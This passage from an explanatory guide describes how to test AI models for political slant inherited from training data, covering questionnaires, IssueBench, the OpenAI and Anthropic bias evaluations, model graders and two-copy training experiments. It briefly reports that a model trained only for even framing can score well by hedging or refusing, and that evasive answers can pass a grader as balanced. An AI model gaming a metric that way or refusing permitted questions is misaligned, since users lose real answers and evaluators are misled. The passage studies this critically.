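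Rebalancing is an alternative to deletion. Albalak and colleagues distinguish filtering, which keeps or removes each document, from mixing, which can also repeat some documents. Repeating pages from the side with fewer of them would balance the numbers without losing any text, but it would also repeat the same few writers' claims and mistakes. Finding new pages from that side is better when they exist.

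The closest experiments change post-training rather than the source pages. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, trained an open model, Qwen3-14B, to treat matched political subjects, such as gun control and the right to bear arms, in the same way. They used about 500 prompts to reward even framing and another 500 to reward helpful answers. The model's score for even framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. They found both rewards necessary, because a model trained only for even framing can score well by hedging or refusing to answer. Removing political text might similarly produce an assistant that seems neutral on rent control because it has little to say.

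No published study appears to have tested this directly. Ceron and colleagues leave the effect of changing the data to future work. A proper test would involve training two versions of the same model, one with the political documents and one with an equal amount of other text in their place. Researchers would then need to measure how accurately each version answers questions about housing law, as well as which side its answers favor.

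## Testing the finished assistant for viewpoints taken from its data

A developer who has followed all seven steps still doesn't know whether those steps changed what users read. The reviewers approved the answers in the dataset, but the assistant will write new ones, which also depend on its base model and on preference optimisation. So the developer has to measure the assistant's viewpoints on the kinds of requests users make, then work out how much of any slant came from the source pages.

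### Why political questionnaires mislead

The quickest test is a political questionnaire. A popular one, the Political Compass Test, has 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The answers place them on an economic scale and a social one.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave the Political Compass Test to ten models in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. When they listed the four answers without requiring the model to pick one, three of the four GPT models never chose. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral, chose about three quarters of the time. In a sample of 100 responses that didn't fit the format, 63 gave arguments for both sides. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they found had avoided this problem by ordering the model to choose.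 A developer who has worked to produce balanced answers can't measure that balance with a test that forces the model to choose.

The forced answers also changed with the wording. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when the researchers asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when they asked for its "view". Across ten wordings of the opening question, it gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements. Its overall position shifted by more than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's positions on the same test in 2020.

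The researchers then had GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model respond to the statements in blog posts, opinion pieces and similar formats. On about a third of the statements, each model usually agreed in the multiple-choice version and disagreed in free writing. Neither model showed the reverse pattern on any statement, so the format seems to have affected the answers regardless of subject. GPT-3.5 also took both sides on 13 statements within free writing. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing what users are likely to do, varying the wording, and limiting claims to the setting tested.

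*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends using a questionnaire, the Political Compass Test, as a consistent and practical way to compare many models. It cites earlier work in which models leaned the same way on several questionnaires. These are good reasons to use a questionnaire to find large differences, but a developer checking a dataset is usually looking for small ones.

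*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) combined three questionnaires with three measures of free text: partisan phrases, policy recommendations and tone toward public figures. Base models looked centrist on the questionnaires but leaned mildly left on the other measures. Rozado suggests that base models often answer questions incoherently, which would make a lean harder to detect with a questionnaire. A developer who relied on a questionnaire alone could wrongly conclude that a base model had no lean to correct.

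Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a forced-choice test in which researchers told two models to name one candidate, without hedging, in each of nearly 500 American races. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface, which doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

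The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives some support to that objection. In this audit, 160 people asked ChatGPT election questions from their own accounts just before the midterms. Only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote contained an outright recommendation. The forced test may have found a real preference, but it can't show whether or how that preference affects ordinary answers.

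### Testing with requests people really make

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built IssueBench, a test based on real conversations with chatbots. They took requests for help with writing and replaced the subject with a blank, giving 3,916 templates such as "write a blog about [issue]". They then combined these with 212 political issues, each in neutral, positive and negative versions, to produce almost 2.5 million prompts.

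The experiments used 1,000 of the templates and collected five answers to each prompt from eight models available in November 2024. One of the eight, Llama 3.1 70B, also graded all the answers, including its own. It placed each one on a five-point scale from entirely positive to entirely negative, with a separate label for refusals. On 500 answers that people had also labelled, it often confused "entirely" with "mostly" but almost never confused positive with negative.

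When the request named an issue neutrally, GPT-4o-mini took the same position in at least half of its answers on 180 of the 212 issues. On 111 of those 180, the position was positive or negative. The model was almost always neutral about "the ethics of abortion" but wrote in favour of "the reduction of carbon emissions" and "the use of gender-inclusive language". Some of this contrast may come from how the issues were worded, because "the ethics of" implies a debate while "the reduction of" describes a goal. A developer adapting the test to housing could check for this by testing "rent control", "the effects of rent control" and "the abolition of rent control".

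The researchers compared the largest model from each of four families with American voters on 20 issues, using a scale from −1 (all opposed) to 1 (all in favour). The voters were volunteers on the website iSideWith. On average, the models were about 0.3 from Democratic voters and 0.8 from Republican voters. Even so, the models were more opposed to the death penalty, at about −0.5, than Democratic voters, who were evenly divided at −0.04.

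A Swedish study used a similar method with newer models and a different baseline, the positions of Sweden's parties. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), researchers collected about 148,000 texts from six models on 107 issues. Five models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok differed clearly on migration, crime and gender. Because the baselines differ, the same answers could place a model near the Democrats in one study and in the centre in the other, so a developer should publish the model's stance on each issue along with any overall label.

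These tests measure a model's default stance but don't show what caused it. Röttger and colleagues point out that a model might support same-sex marriage because its developer trained it to encourage fairness and kindness, or for some other reason. A dataset builder can't tell from such a result whether changing the source pages would help.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for bias

Developers have built tests of their own. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally liberal through neutral to emotionally conservative. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as requests for essays in favour of each party's healthcare policy.

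| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500 | 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task |
| What counts as bias | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals | Less helpful or less well-supported answers for one side. Counterarguments and refusals have separate scores. |
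| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Scale | 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased | Percentage, where 100% is fully even-handed |
| Scores | o3 0.138, GPT-4o 0.107, GPT-5 models about 30% lower than earlier ones | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, Llama 4 66% |

OpenAI found little bias on neutral questions and more on emotional ones, especially those with a liberal slant. Even the example answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero for bias, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for declaring one unbiased.

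It also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If about 5.75% of them were political, the same share as in American conversations with Claude, then fewer than about 0.17% of the political responses would show signs of bias, which is still low but 17 times the published figure.

Anthropic's comparison between companies is a little uneven because it tested the Claude, Grok and Llama models with their usual system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic says these instructions can noticeably affect the result. Both companies have since replaced the models they tested, but Anthropic still reports on political even-handedness in a section of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos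 5.1, published in September.

A high score on paired requests doesn't rule out the slant that one-sided web pages might cause. An assistant could write equally good essays for and against rent control, then answer "What are the effects of rent control?" with only the tenants' group's claims. GPT-4o-mini behaved somewhat like this in IssueBench, where it usually argued either side on request but still had a default position on most issues. OpenAI's neutral questions are a better check for this slant.

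Even-handedness can also conflict with due weight. Anthropic's grader checks whether both answers have similar depth and strength of evidence. An honest assistant can't meet that standard when 14 studies support one conclusion and one supports the other. The paired test therefore suits questions of value better than questions of fact.

### When a model does the grading

Grading thousands of answers by hand would be slow, so both companies used their own models as graders. A company may have trained its assistant and its grader towards the same idea of objectivity. The grader could then approve answers because they resemble what it would have written.

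Anthropic checked for bias in its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by having other models grade some of the same answers. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of even-handedness judgements and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. These figures are less impressive than they look because most pairs of answers pass. Two graders that each approved a random 90% of pairs would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). High agreement also doesn't rule out a bias that both graders learned from similar web text.

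Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes 250 prompts that GPT-5 graded again. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes called a pair of answers even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A developer who used only GPT-5 as a grader might count such evasive answers as balanced.

A grader's errors can vary by subject. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, asked four models to label news articles as left, centre or right. All four placed election articles too far right more often than too far left. On articles about race, three of them erred to the left more often. Checking a grader on election coverage would therefore be a poor test of how it judges text about housing.

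Users can judge the answers instead. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Andrew Hall and two co-authors measured bias by asking users, who overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. Asking users shows whether people will trust an assistant, but users can't notice that a view is missing if they have never heard of it.

When a model grades answers for a dataset check, asking it narrow questions is safer than asking whether an answer is "biased". The grader can record whether the answer supports rent control, whether it attributes each contested claim, and which views from a written list it mentions. The list should come from the source review, so that the grader doesn't decide which views belong in the debate. Two people should then label a few hundred of the same answers without knowing which model wrote them.

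### Comparing two copies that differ only in their data

The developer can test whether curation caused a change by adapting the rent control experiment proposed earlier. They would train one copy of the assistant on ordinary web-derived pairs and another on the curated pairs, keeping everything else the same. Someone evaluating another developer's dataset can run the same test by fine-tuning an open base model on the published pairs.

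Both copies then answer the same open questions, such as "What happens when a city limits rents?" None of these questions should appear in the training pairs. Each needs several wordings and a version in every language the assistant is meant to serve, checked by a fluent speaker. The developer should report results for each language before averaging them, because a slant towards tenants in English and one towards landlords in German could cancel out.

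Web search and memory should be off during the test. Search results can add their own slant, and OpenAI left them out of its test because separate systems choose the sources. The Algorithms+Elections Project found that ChatGPT's answers moved slightly towards the user's own party when memory was on. A second run with the product's normal settings would show what users will see.

In an invented example, a developer writes 50 questions about rent control, each in four wordings and two languages, so each copy of the assistant gives 400 answers. Supportive answers score 1, neutral answers 0 and opposing answers −1.

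| Result | Ordinary copy | Curated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers for rent control | 180 | 132 |
| Answers against rent control | 60 | 88 |
| Neutral answers | 160 | 180 |
| Average stance | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Answers that attribute their contested claims | 60 | 220 |
| Answers that mention people looking for a flat | 20 | 24 |

The average stance fell by 0.19. To see how much this could depend on the choice of questions, the developer calculates the difference between the copies for each question, averaged over its eight versions. If the standard deviation of these 50 differences is 0.55, the 95% confidence interval is

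0.19 ± 2.01 × 0.55 / √50 = 0.19 ± 0.16,

or from 0.03 to 0.35. The curated copy probably does lean less towards rent control, but the reduction could be tiny or larger than the whole of the original lean.

Eight versions of one question are much more alike than eight different questions, so treating the 400 answers as independent would give an interval that is too narrow, from 0.09 to 0.29. Adding questions therefore improves the estimate more than adding wordings, though halving the interval's width would take about 200 questions.

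The other rows are at least as useful. Attribution rose from 15% of answers to 55%, which the stance score doesn't measure. People looking for a flat appear in 5% of one copy's answers and 6% of the other's, so curation barely changed how often they appear. The record for the Marbury answer had already listed this gap. Further training on the same pairs probably won't close it, so the developer would have to find new sources.

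The interval covers only these two copies. Training involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so two copies trained on identical data will differ somewhat. If a second ordinary copy scored 0.14, much of the apparent improvement could be luck. The ChatGPT audit made a similar check by having each participant ask every question twice with memory off, which showed how much answers varied without personalisation. Personalised answers differed by only about 0.1 points more than that on a seven-point scale, an effect too small to separate from ordinary variation without the repeated questions.

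A stance closer to zero isn't automatically better, because the curated copy might have reached 0.11 by saying "it depends" and leaving out what the studies found. The developer has to check the facts in its answers and compare the answers with the target for balance chosen earlier. It is also worth including questions on unrelated subjects, because narrow fine-tuning can change answers on subjects far from its topic.

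### Tracing an answer back to training text

When an answer looks slanted, a developer may want to know which page it came from. With an open model, anyone can search the training data. OLMoTrace, released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2025 for its Olmo models, finds word sequences in an answer that also appear verbatim in the model's training text. It prioritises long and unusual sequences and shows the documents that contain them, usually within seconds.

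Suppose an assistant writes "Owners who cannot earn a market return sell up or stop making repairs", and the tool finds that sentence on the estate agent's page from the earlier example. The match proves that the sentence was in the training data. It can also reveal a fault in the pipeline, such as a missed copy of the landlords' page or a pair that lost its attribution.

The match with the estate agent's page is not evidence that the claim is true, and it doesn't prove that the page caused the answer. The model may have learned the claim from the landlords' own page, from dozens of paraphrases, or from all of them together, and it might have given much the same answer without the estate agent's page. To test for cause, the developer would have to remove the matching passages, train another copy and ask the question again.

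Failure to find a match proves even less. If a model rewrote the page, the search would find the rewritten pair but not the original, unless the developer stored the page's address. A search also can't detect omissions, because there are no words to match. Tracing therefore works best for copied sentences, and the two-copy test works better for slants that come from many pages at once.

For closed models, outsiders can only look for signs of memorisation, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese government phrases.

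### The US government's neutrality rule

Companies that sell language models to the US government also face an outside standard. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it should be a nonpartisan tool, and that its developer should not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 on putting these principles into contracts.

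Supporters argue that public agencies should not pay for tools that put ideology ahead of accuracy. The order's main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and America's founders. Supporters can also point out that the rule covers only government purchases, so companies can still sell other models to everyone else.

Critics reply that the order itself isn't neutral, because it names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma. They also worry that officials could use contracts to pressure companies over what their models say. A company that sells one model to everybody may change it for all users to keep a government customer. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's publication of its test to the administration's campaign against "woke AI", though Anthropic had been reporting assessments of political bias since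 that February.

Anthropic notes that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", which is a practical difficulty for both sides. An official who wanted a low score could choose a forced-choice questionnaire, and a company that wanted a high one could choose paired essays.

The word "intentionally" matters most for web-derived data. A developer who trained on the landlords' page without noticing its slant did not intend to build in a partisan judgement, so that part of the rule may not apply. The order allows companies to show compliance by disclosing documents such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations. The results of a two-copy test would give evidence about the pages behind the assistant's answers, but a system prompt with an instruction to be neutral would not.
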